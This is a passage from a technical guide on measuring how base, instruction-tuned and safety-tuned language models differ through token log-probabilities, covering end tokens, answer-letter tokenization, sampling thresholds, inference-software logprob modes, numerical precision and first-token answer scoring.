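The versions also end their output with different tokens. Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.1* lists an end-of-text token that only base models generate. The instruction-tuned versions produce an end-of-turn token, or an end-of-message token if a tool has to run before they continue. Qwen's models similarly use one token after each pretraining document and another after each turn of a conversation. Most software stops generating at a single designated end token, which Qwen sets to the end-of-turn token. With that setting, a base version could finish one document and continue into an unrelated one.

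End tokens also affect the probabilities of ordinary tokens. If the instruction-tuned version ends its turn after "Canberra" with a probability of 0.95, a full stop can have a probability of at most 0.05 there, even if it had 0.40 in the base version. This may look like a change in punctuation when only the way the model ends its answer has changed. Comparing the ratio of the full stop's probability to the comma's in each version avoids this problem.

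KL divergence is far more sensitive to these differences. In an invented example, the instruction-tuned version gives 0.95 to its end-of-turn token and 0.05 to ordinary tokens. The base version gives 0.30 to its end-of-text token and 0.70 to the same ordinary tokens in the same proportions. If the base version's output vector for the end-of-turn token is zero, that token's logit is 0 in every context. If the exponentials of all the logits sum to $e^{15}$, the token's probability is $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003. If training had pushed the logit down to −15, the probability would be $e^{-30}$. The divergence of the instruction-tuned version from the base version depends on how the researcher treats these tokens.

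| Treatment of the end tokens | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Separate tokens, base logit of 0 for end-of-turn | 14.1 |
| Separate tokens, base logit of −15 for end-of-turn | 28.3 |
| Merged into one event, "the text ends here" | 0.96 |
| Removed, with the remaining probabilities rescaled | 0 |

The base version almost never produces the end-of-turn token in either of the first two rows, so the difference of 14 nats between them has practically no behavioural meaning. Merging the tokens is best if the question includes stopping, because it keeps the real difference between 0.95 and 0.30. Removing them makes more sense if the question is only about the words. A study that averages the divergence over many positions should report which treatment it used because, depending on the treatment, a few ends of turns could contribute most of the total.

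Rounding can make the divergence infinite or undefined. Sixteen-bit half precision rounds a probability of $e^{-30}$ to zero, so the formula divides by zero. If both versions' probabilities for the same token are rounded to zero, software may return "not a number" for the whole sum. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits in 32-bit precision normally avoids this, but software that returns only the most likely tokens still leaves the others without probabilities.

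Another solution is to choose a comparison that doesn't depend on stopping. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on which of two software tools they would call. The base versions did not end their turns, so their generated text could not be scored as tool calls. Zhan and colleagues therefore gave both versions the same text up to the tool's name and subtracted one tool's logit from the other's. End tokens cancel out of this difference, but it can't show whether the base version would have reached that point by itself.

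### Several spellings of one answer

"A", " A" with a leading space, "a" and "Answer: A" all give the same answer, but they are different token sequences with separate probabilities. An instruction-tuned version often begins its reply right after a line break, so it tends to use "A" without the space. A base version continuing a line that ends in "Answer:" tends to use " A". The invented probabilities below show how measuring only one spelling can mislead.

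| Start of the reply | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| " A" | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "A" | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| "a" | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| "Answer: A" | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The versions choose A equally often, but tuning shifts probability from " A" (with a leading space) to "A". A researcher who looked only at " A" would wrongly conclude that tuning had nearly eliminated the answer, and looking only at "A" would make the answer seem 23 times as likely as before.

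The probabilities of different token sequences can be added if no sequence is the beginning of another, because then no reply can match two of them. If the base version starts with "Answer" 20% of the time and continues with ": A" in 75% of those cases, the sequence "Answer: A" contributes 0.15 to the sum.

It is easy to count replies twice by adding the probabilities of a string and a longer string that begins with it. If " A" followed by a closing bracket has a probability of 0.24, that 0.24 is already included in the 0.30 for " A". For the same reason, the list can contain "Answer" or "Answer: A" but not both. "Answer: A" is the right choice because "Answer" also covers replies that go on to choose B.

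A related error is to count replies that begin with the letter but don't choose the option, such as "A common view is that...". To exclude them, a researcher can count " A" only when a bracket, a full stop, a line break or an end token follows. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) formally distinguishes the probability that a text starts with a given string, called the prefix probability, from the probability of the complete string, which includes a final end-of-string event. For Llama models, that event is the end-of-text token in the base version and the end-of-turn token in the instruction-tuned version. If a researcher used the end-of-turn token for both, almost none of the base version's answers would count as complete.

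Longer answers need a more general rule, because a token can extend past the end of the string. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the probability that a text begins with the string $\sigma$ as a finite sum. Conditioned on a prompt $x$, it is

$$P(\sigma \mid x) = \sum_{\delta \in C(\sigma)} P(\delta \mid x)$$

The covering $C(\sigma)$ is the set of token sequences whose text begins with $\sigma$ only once the last token is included. For the string "Canb", it includes the token "Canberra", if the vocabulary has it, and also "Can" followed by "berra". It excludes "Canberra" followed by a full stop, which would be double counted because the sum already includes those texts under "Canberra". A covering is too broad for answer letters, because the covering of "A" includes "An", "Australia" and every other token that starts with A.

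*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) describes an efficient way to find every sequence by searching backwards from the end of the string. For each candidate last token, the method considers only the standard tokenization of the string before it. The number of model runs is at most the length of the string times the length of the longest token, and usually much smaller. The method leaves out non-standard splits, which can also have some probability under the model.

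### The space before the answer letter

Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. The space after the colon can be part of the prompt, so that the answer token is a bare letter such as "D", or part of the answer token, as in " D". In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, these are separate tokens with the IDs 35 and 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both conventions on 15 models, using MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 fields.

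All 15 models were more accurate when the space was part of the answer token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Most gains were between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11% on another benchmark, HellaSwag. Including the space also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.31% to 81.93% with the bare letter, but Qwen led by 83.24% to 82.60% with the space included.

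Four of the models were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions, with the following accuracies in percent.

| Model | Base, "X" | Instruction-tuned, "X" | Base, " X" | Instruction-tuned, " X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.43 | 57.95 | 57.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 67.28 | 63.93 | 68.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16 | 82.31 | 76.64 | 82.60 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 59.70 | 60.28 | 60.05 |

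Adding the space raised accuracy more for the base version than for the instruction-tuned version in three of the four pairs, so using the bare letter made tuning look more beneficial in those pairs. For Gemma 3 4B, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 1.18 points with the bare letter and lowered it by 0.18 points with the space. The 0.18-point drop is too small to show that tuning did harm, but it removes most of the evidence that tuning helped.

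The convention also affected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Including the space cut the error for the base version of Gemma 3 4B from 7.40 to 1.74, the fourfold improvement that *Mind the Gap* highlights. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell by a factor of about five, from 2.58 to 0.50. But it stayed at about 20.3 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and rose from 3.91 to 4.87 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

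The gains probably occur because the tokenizer normally joins the space and the letter, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is unusual input. Results with numbered options support this. Llama 3.1's tokenizer never joins a space to a digit, so both conventions produce the same tokens and gave the same accuracy, 62.21%. The gains persisted with five worked examples in the prompt, but after step-by-step reasoning they were small and no longer significant.

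*Mind the Gap* recommends always including the leading space in the answer token. This is sensible for prompts that end in "Answer:", but not for every chat template. When the assistant's turn opens after a line break, the first token is normally the letter without a space. If each version receives its own format, the researcher may therefore need to read the probability of " A" in one version and "A" in the other, or add the two probabilities in both versions.

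### Checking the tokens

The simplest check is to tokenize a varied set of texts with both versions' tokenizers and compare the IDs, which can differ even when the versions share a vocabulary. Soon after releasing OLMo 2, its developers learned that the base and instruction-tuned versions used different rules for splitting text before tokenization. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that they retrained the instruction-tuned models with the base version's rules and relabelled the first releases as previews.

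The comparison should use the complete prompt, including whatever the software adds. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of small fine-tuned add-ons to language models, accidentally gave every model a second start-of-text token in one test. In a repeat on 35 documents in the training format, the add-ons' measured gain over the base model was 0.057 smaller than with the original chat wrapper, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction from −0.069 to 0.183. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the original wrapper mattered, and the repeat changed the whole wrapper, so it could not isolate the effect of the extra token. Han reports lower accuracy when fine-tuning examples start with two such tokens and later prompts start with one, but he gives no figures. Hugging Face's guidance, cited in the write-up of his talk, is to prevent duplicates either by having the template function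 produce the token IDs directly or by switching off automatic special tokens when tokenizing text that already has the template.

A version can share a token's ID without having learned the token, so the next check is to inspect the markers' vectors. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists the IDs as 128006, 128007 and 128009 for the Llama markers, and 151644 and 151645 for the Qwen markers. If the model has separate input and output vectors, an input vector much shorter than those of ordinary tokens suggests that training never adjusted it. Checking only for exact zeros would miss markers with small random vectors. For models that use one vector for both purposes, Land and Bartolo instead measure how close a token's vector is in direction to the average vector of known unused tokens.

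Asking the model to repeat a suspected token then confirms whether it is undertrained. An ordinary token gets a high probability on these prompts, so a probability that stays below 1% on all of them indicates an undertrained token. In an older OLMo model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, testing only the 2% that looked most suspicious from the vector measurements found 175 undertrained tokens, and testing the whole vocabulary found 191. The measurements are therefore a good guide to which tokens need testing. A start-of-text token can pass the input check and still fail the repetition test, because the model reads it but never has to produce it.

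The last check is that tokenizing the prompt and answer together gives the same IDs as tokenizing them separately and joining the lists. If it doesn't, the boundary between them cuts through a token, as it does when "Answer: " and "D" are tokenized separately. In an example from hamel.dev, joining the lists gave the IDs 6504, 13 and 32001, while tokenizing the same text as one string gave only 6504 and 32001, without the line break (13). In another example, the same opening bracket had the ID 518 by one method and 29961 by the other. Printing each ID beside its decoded text makes such differences visible.

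## Sampling thresholds and the probabilities that software reports

Even when two versions receive the right tokens, their sampled answers may not follow the probabilities that their logits imply, because most software rescales the distribution and removes the least likely tokens before sampling. Some programs report log-probabilities from before these steps and others from after them, and many report them for only the top few tokens.

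### From logits to a sampled token

Penalties against repetition usually come first. If a token has already occurred $c_i$ times in the answer, a frequency penalty $a_f$ and a presence penalty $a_p$ lower its logit:

$$z_i' = z_i - a_f c_i - a_p\,[c_i > 0]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the token has occurred and 0 otherwise. Neither penalty affects the first token of an answer, because the model has not yet written anything. A third kind, the repetition penalty, divides positive logits by a number above 1 and multiplies negative ones by it. It often applies to tokens in the prompt too, so it can make the letters A and B less likely because the question lists them. Its strength also depends on the size of the logits. With a penalty of 1.1, a logit of 10 falls by 0.9 and a logit of 20 by 1.8. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the same penalty can have different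 effects on two versions with identical probabilities.

Next, the software usually divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log of the ratio between any two token probabilities by $T$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one flattens the distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

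Thresholds then remove the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and keeps the first $n$, where

$$n = \min\left\{m : \sum_{r=1}^{m} p_{(r)} \ge p\right\}$$

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction $f$ of the largest, $p_i \ge f \cdot p_{(1)}$. With min-p or any other threshold rule, the software then divides the kept tokens' probabilities by their sum and draws one token.

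Top-$k$ sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that this can let gibberish through when the distribution is sharp and exclude reasonable words when it is flat. Min-p instead sets the cut-off at a fraction of the top token's probability. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a fraction of 10% gives a cut-off of 0.08 when the top token has probability 0.8, and 0.005 when it has probability 0.05. But min-p uses no other information about the distribution, and *Top-H Decoding* (2025) points out that two distributions with the same top probability can differ widely in how they spread the remaining probability.

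### One threshold applied to three versions

Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 has very different effects on the three versions in the invented example.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Safety-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability removed | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sampled A | 46% | 80% | 0% |
| Sampled B | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| Raw probability of "I" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
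| Sampled "I" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the base version, the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.60, so the sampler must add nine of the tokens with probability 0.03 to reach the 0.85 threshold. In the instruction-tuned version, A and B add up to 0.90. In the safety-tuned version, "I" passes the threshold on its own.

Top-p removes at most 15% of the probability here, but a rare answer can lie entirely within that 15%. A token is kept only if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than the threshold. For "I", that sum is 0.99 in the base version, 0.90 in the instruction-tuned version and zero in the safety-tuned version. The base and instruction-tuned versions would therefore never produce a refusal that opens with "I", even in a million samples. Raising the threshold to 0.91 would restore "I" in the instruction-tuned version, at 2.2% of samples, but not in the base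 version. A researcher who looked only at those samples might conclude that instruction tuning had created refusals, when it had raised their probability from 1% to 2%.

The order in which the sampler applies temperature and the threshold also affects which tokens it keeps. Suppose the researcher samples the instruction-tuned version with a temperature of 0.7 and the same threshold of 0.85. If temperature comes first, it raises A's probability to 0.86, so the sampler keeps only A and never produces B. If the threshold comes first, the sampler keeps both, and B gets 12% of the samples. The order doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. At temperatures above 1 the effect reverses, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) warns that top-p and min-p then admit more unlikely tokens.

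*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested both orders for top-p and min-p. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 on the seven models in the main comparison. This is reassuring for benchmark scores, but accuracy can stay steady even when the frequency of a rare answer drops to zero.

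Temperature can have a much larger effect, which depends partly on post-training. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with up to ten options. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. The losses came from answers that ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which was post-trained differently from the same base model, lost 19.

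Thresholds restored most of the lost accuracy. For every fragile model that La Rosa tested with thresholds, the best one brought accuracy at temperature 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For the robust models, no threshold improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Two tuned versions of one model can therefore look very different at a high temperature without thresholds and much more alike with them, even though neither version's weights have changed.

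### Default settings

If a researcher doesn't choose sampling settings, the software uses defaults that someone else chose. La Rosa looked up several default temperatures in July 2026. The settings file of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives 0.6, the program llama.cpp uses 0.8, and the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic use 1.0. Mistral's pages for its instruction-tuned models recommend 0.15. If token A is twice as likely as token B at a temperature of 1.0 and no other token is possible, A appears in 67% of samples at that temperature, 70% at 0.8, 76% at 0.6 and 99% at 0.15.

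La Rosa's list includes no base version, so it doesn't show whether base and tuned releases of the same model typically have different defaults. A researcher can quickly compare the two settings files, but setting every value explicitly is safer. Estimating the model's own probabilities by sampling requires a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1, no top-k or min-p limit, and no penalties. The developer's recommended settings are appropriate for estimating how often users of that version will see an answer.

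### Raw and processed log-probabilities

Reading log-probabilities directly avoids sampling, but the software may already have applied the sampling settings to them. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has four modes for returning these values in its current engine, V1. The "raw" modes return values before any adjustment, and the "processed" modes return them after applying penalties, temperature, top-k and top-p. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned version with a temperature of 0.7, followed by a top-p of 0.85. The raw logits are invented to fit that version's probabilities.

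| Mode | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| `raw_logits` | 12.00 | 10.61 |
| `raw_logprobs` | −0.33 | −1.71 |
| `processed_logits` | 17.14 | −∞ |
| `processed_logprobs` | 0 | −∞ |

All four rows describe the same weights and the same prompt. The raw log-probabilities are the right ones for measuring how training changed the model. The processed log-probabilities describe what the sampler could choose, and their infinite values make a KL divergence infinite or undefined.

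vLLM's V1 engine returns raw log-probabilities by default. The documentation lists this as a change from the previous engine, V0, which implies that V0 processed the values at least somewhat before returning them. *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a test posted on vLLM's forum, is consistent with this. It recomputed vLLM's log-probabilities in Hugging Face's Transformers library after dividing the logits by the temperature, and the median relative difference was under 3%.

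Upgrading vLLM halfway through a study could therefore create a difference between model versions. At a temperature of 0.7 without thresholds, the log-probability of A in the example would be −0.15 if processed and −0.33 if raw. A researcher can recover the raw difference between two answers' log-probabilities by multiplying the processed difference by $T$, but cannot recover the probability of a token that a threshold has removed.

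### Lists that leave out tokens

Many interfaces return only the $K$ likeliest tokens. A token that isn't on the list still has a maximum probability. It can't exceed the smallest probability on the list, and it can't exceed what remains after subtracting the whole list from 1:

$$0 \le p_{\text{missing}} \le \min\left(p_{(K)},\; 1 - \sum_{r=1}^{K} p_{(r)}\right)$$

Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 0.01 in one version and is missing from the other version's list, whose smallest entry is 0.0004. Its probability is then at least 25 times lower in the second version. The factor has no upper limit, because the missing probability could be almost zero. If the token is missing from both lists, the lists don't show which version gives it the higher probability.

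A list of top tokens can cover nearly all the probability and still omit the token of interest. In *HALT*, a paper describing a detector for false statements in model output, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) measured how much probability the top tokens cover in 12 language models.

| Tokens on the list | Probability covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

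Twenty tokens are enough for a detector that summarises the shape of the distribution. But the remaining 0.3% to 5% of the probability can include a rare answer that safety researchers want to measure. In the invented base version, the fifteen most likely tokens cover 99% of the probability and leave out only the refusal.

Longer lists don't entirely solve the problem. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, the study with five prompt variants, requested the top 200 tokens, but at least one answer letter was still missing in 21.4% of MMLU-Pro examples and in 16% of examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The missing letters had little probability, however. For each combination of model, dataset and prompt, the letters that did appear had, on average, more than 96% of the answer letters' total probability.

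Researchers handle answer options missing from the reported list in different ways. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* leaves missing letters out of its calculation, which amounts to giving them zero probability. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate moral statements from 0 to 5. They gave each missing digit the smallest log-probability on the list, which they acknowledge slightly overstates both the digit's probability and the model's uncertainty. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared models' answers with surveys from 59 countries. They gave missing options a capped share of the leftover probability, a method from Santurkar and colleagues (2023).

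The value assigned to missing options hardly matters for common answers. Suppose A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.30, C and D are missing from the list, and the smallest probability listed is 0.0005. After renormalisation over the four options, A gets 66.7% if the missing options count as zero and 66.6% if each gets 0.0005. But the natural log of the ratio of A to C is infinite in the first case and 7.1 in the second.

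The value used for missing tokens also matters when the model gives all the answer options very little probability, as a safety-tuned version may do when it refuses. Suppose A has 0.0006, B is missing and the smallest reported probability is 0.0004. A's share is 100% if B is set to zero and 60% if B is set to 0.0004, the maximum it could have. A researcher can calculate the result with zero and with the maximum for every missing token, and report the range.

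With open weights, a researcher can usually get the exact log-probability of an answer, however improbable, by adding the answer to the prompt and having the software return the log-probability of each prompt token. Shapiro and colleagues used a similar method to get log-probabilities for existing responses. The method is somewhat slower in vLLM's V1 engine, which has to recompute the whole prompt instead of reusing stored results.

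### Access to closed models

The evidence for commercial interfaces is patchy and mostly concerns OpenAI. Costa and colleagues studied fifteen models from six families, but they present log-probability results only for five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller variants), for which they obtained top-20 lists. For the main comparison they asked every model each question ten times, since sampling works on every interface. Shapiro and colleagues describe 20 tokens as the limit of most interfaces but don't list the providers.

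This section doesn't establish which providers return log-probabilities for their newest models. Access can differ between models from the same company, so the only reliable way to check is to send a request to the exact model and record the date and the length of the list of log-probabilities it returns. Comparing versions also requires the base version, which companies seldom offer for closed models, so most such comparisons depend on open-weight models.

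Where lists are available, they are easy to misread. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user was puzzled that the model nearly always gave a score of 8 although "8" appeared to have a probability of about $10^{-11}$. Another user suggested that the first user had probably read the wrong position in the structured output, and got sensible values for yes-or-no questions from both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If a token that the model produced appears to have a probability near zero, the first thing to check is whether the value was read from the right position.

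### Numerical noise

Even with identical weights, raw log-probabilities can vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for a number's digits, compared with 10 in float16. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that GPU routines called kernels may split a sum differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. A prompt's probabilities can therefore depend on the other prompts in its batch. In a 2025 analysis that the paper cites, He and Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main source of variation at a temperature of zero and provided kernels that avoid it.

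Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, across the configurations.

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
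|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, whose long answers give a small error more chances to change a token and therefore the text that follows. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviations in bfloat16 were between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

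In one of their examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know". The log of the ratio between the two probabilities changed by 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. Rounding one logit in that range to the next available value would be enough to produce this change.

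To measure such noise, a researcher should score the same tokens twice instead of generating two answers, because generated answers stop being comparable after the first different token. For each token $i$, the noise is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$d_i = \ln p_i^{(1)} - \ln p_i^{(2)}$$

Repeating the run with identical settings shows only whether the calculation is repeatable, since both runs may contain the same rounding error. The second run should therefore use a different batch size, different software or 32-bit precision. In the vLLM forum test, which compared vLLM with Transformers on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, the median difference in probability was only 0.0001, but the largest was 0.089. One token had a probability of 0.512 in vLLM and 0.548 in Transformers. Applying a separate softmax to vLLM's own logits removed the difference for that token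 but reduced the average error across the whole test only slightly.

### A scoring protocol for checkpoints

A controlled study of OLMo 2 is a good example of how to score text across training stages. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a document once raises its probability. They repeated the midtraining of the 1-billion-parameter model with thousands of documents inserted, used the official run as a control, and put both models through the same post-training. The inserted documents gained 0.0221 nats per token more than similar held-out documents, so even small measurement errors could have distorted the result.

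They converted every document to token IDs once and gave the same IDs to all the models. Each document ended with one end-of-text token and had no start-of-text token. They split long documents into separate windows of 4,096 tokens, as in training, and skipped the first position of each window because it has no preceding text. They ran each window alone, without padding, so batching could not affect the result. The weights were in bfloat16, but the final log-softmax used 32-bit precision. The post-trained models received the same plain text, without a chat template.

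Banaei and colleagues then tested the protocol. They scored the final midtraining checkpoints of both runs twice and got identical results for every document. Because they used different software for the midtraining and post-trained checkpoints, they also ran both programs on the same weights. In 32-bit precision on a CPU, the log-probabilities matched bit for bit. In bfloat16 on a GPU, the averages for 1,121 documents differed by a median of 0.00023 nats per token and by at most 0.0029. The two midtraining runs also used different attention kernels, but a 32-bit check on 327 documents showed with 95% confidence that the resulting error was at most 2% of the measured effect.

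These errors are tiny partly because each score is an average over many tokens. A study that reads one answer token per prompt doesn't average over tokens, so its errors can be larger. The gap between 0.512 and 0.548 in the forum test is 0.067 nats, about three times the effect that Banaei and colleagues measured. If single-token errors had a standard deviation of 0.05 nats and were independent, averaging over 500 prompts would reduce the error of the mean to about 0.002. But averaging doesn't remove errors that are always in the same direction, so both versions should run with the same precision, batch size and software.

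## Reading an answer from the probability of its first token

A researcher with accurate log-probabilities still has to decide which of them represent an answer. The usual method is to ask a multiple-choice question, compare the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply, and count the most probable letter as the model's answer. This assumes that the reply begins with the answer, which is true more often for some versions of a model than for others.

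### Why researchers score letters

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, explain why the method suited older models. Some had a final layer that could output only the permitted options. Early base models such as GPT-3 could write anything, but they followed instructions so poorly that their text was hard to interpret. Researchers ranked the options by probability instead. The method also avoids the need to find the answer in a long reply.

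Instruction-tuned versions write readable answers, but these often start with something other than the answer's letter, such as "Sure", "The answer is" or a refusal. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat models always began with a space token, and that Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the results only slightly more robust.

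The probability of the first token can also be nearly unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on GSM8K problems and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Yet it solved nearly as many problems when forced to begin with one of the less likely tokens. The base version spread its probability across more first tokens, and the less likely ones led to fewer correct answers.

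Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* warns that first-token probabilities don't measure their final answers. Researchers often switch the reasoning off. Qwen3's template then inserts an empty thinking block, and the answer letter can follow immediately. This lets researchers read the letter's probability, but the result describes the model without its reasoning.

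If $O$ is the set of option tokens and a reply that opens with a letter always chooses that option, the probability that the model ends up choosing A is

$$P(\text{choose A}) = p_A + \sum_{t \notin O} p_t \, P(\text{choose A} \mid t)$$

The probability that a model chooses an answer is the sum over all replies that give that answer, but first-token scoring counts only the replies that open with it. Suppose a model opens with "The" 90% of the time, with A 8% and with B 2%. If 30% of the replies that open with "The" go on to choose A and 70% choose B, the model chooses A in 35% of all replies and B in 65%, even though A is four times as likely as B at the first token.

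### Option mass and renormalisation

The option mass $\mu$ is the total probability of the listed answers. Renormalisation divides each answer's probability by it:

$$\mu = \sum_{j \in O} p_j, \qquad q_A = \frac{p_A}{\mu}$$

In the invented example with options A and B, this gives the following results.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Safety-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option mass | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
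| A, renormalised | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B, renormalised | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The renormalised probabilities are the same in the two tuned versions, although the probability of the refusal opening rises from 0.02 in the instruction-tuned version to 0.95 in the safety-tuned one. Since $p_A = \mu q_A$, the factor by which A's probability changes is the product of the factors for option mass, $\mu$, and A's share, $q_A$. A is 45 times less likely in the safety-tuned version than in the instruction-tuned one, entirely because option mass is 45 times smaller. From the base version to the instruction-tuned one, A becomes 1.8 times as likely, because option mass is multiplied by 1.5 and A's share by 1.2.

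A study should therefore report the option mass beside every renormalised figure. The mass also limits how much the letter probabilities show about the final answer, because the probability that the model ends up choosing A must lie between $p_A$ and $p_A + 1 - \mu$. This range is 0.72 to 0.82 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.016 to 0.996 for the safety-tuned one.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a model failing to enter "answer mode" and choosing the wrong candidate once it has. The two errors need different remedies because the first is a problem of format or instruction following.

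*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that if a model follows instructions reasonably well, the relative probabilities of the letters are meaningful even when the option mass is low because the reply would open with filler. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found cases that support this view and cases that contradict it.

Their main prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter. It then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would answer correctly, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question instead. The models' median option mass for the five numbers ranged from about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. The renormalised forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the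 probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

Guo and colleagues also had the same models judge whether a proposed answer was true. "True" and "False" again had almost no probability, with medians of at most $5.1 \times 10^{-8}$ on TriviaQA, but this time the renormalised probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUC 0.86). Tiny probabilities can evidently contain useful information, so a low option mass is a reason to check the score against actual outcomes rather than dismiss it.

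A high option mass can also be misleading. When Guo and colleagues added a leading space to the five ratings of another test, the option mass on one Qwen3 model rose from 0.00001 to 0.99. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so the first token could no longer distinguish them.

### Disagreement with the written answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the most probable letter differed from the answer a model went on to write. It tested six chat models on MMLU and on 414 opinion-survey questions, using trained classifiers to read the written answers. The MMLU results, in percent, were as follows.

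| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |

Two methods can have similar accuracies and still disagree on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods gave different answers to 15.1% of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 0.8 points.

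Wang and colleagues asked each survey question ten times with the options in different orders. The mismatch for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced it for five of the six models. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" was much less effective. With that example in the prompt, C was the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction.

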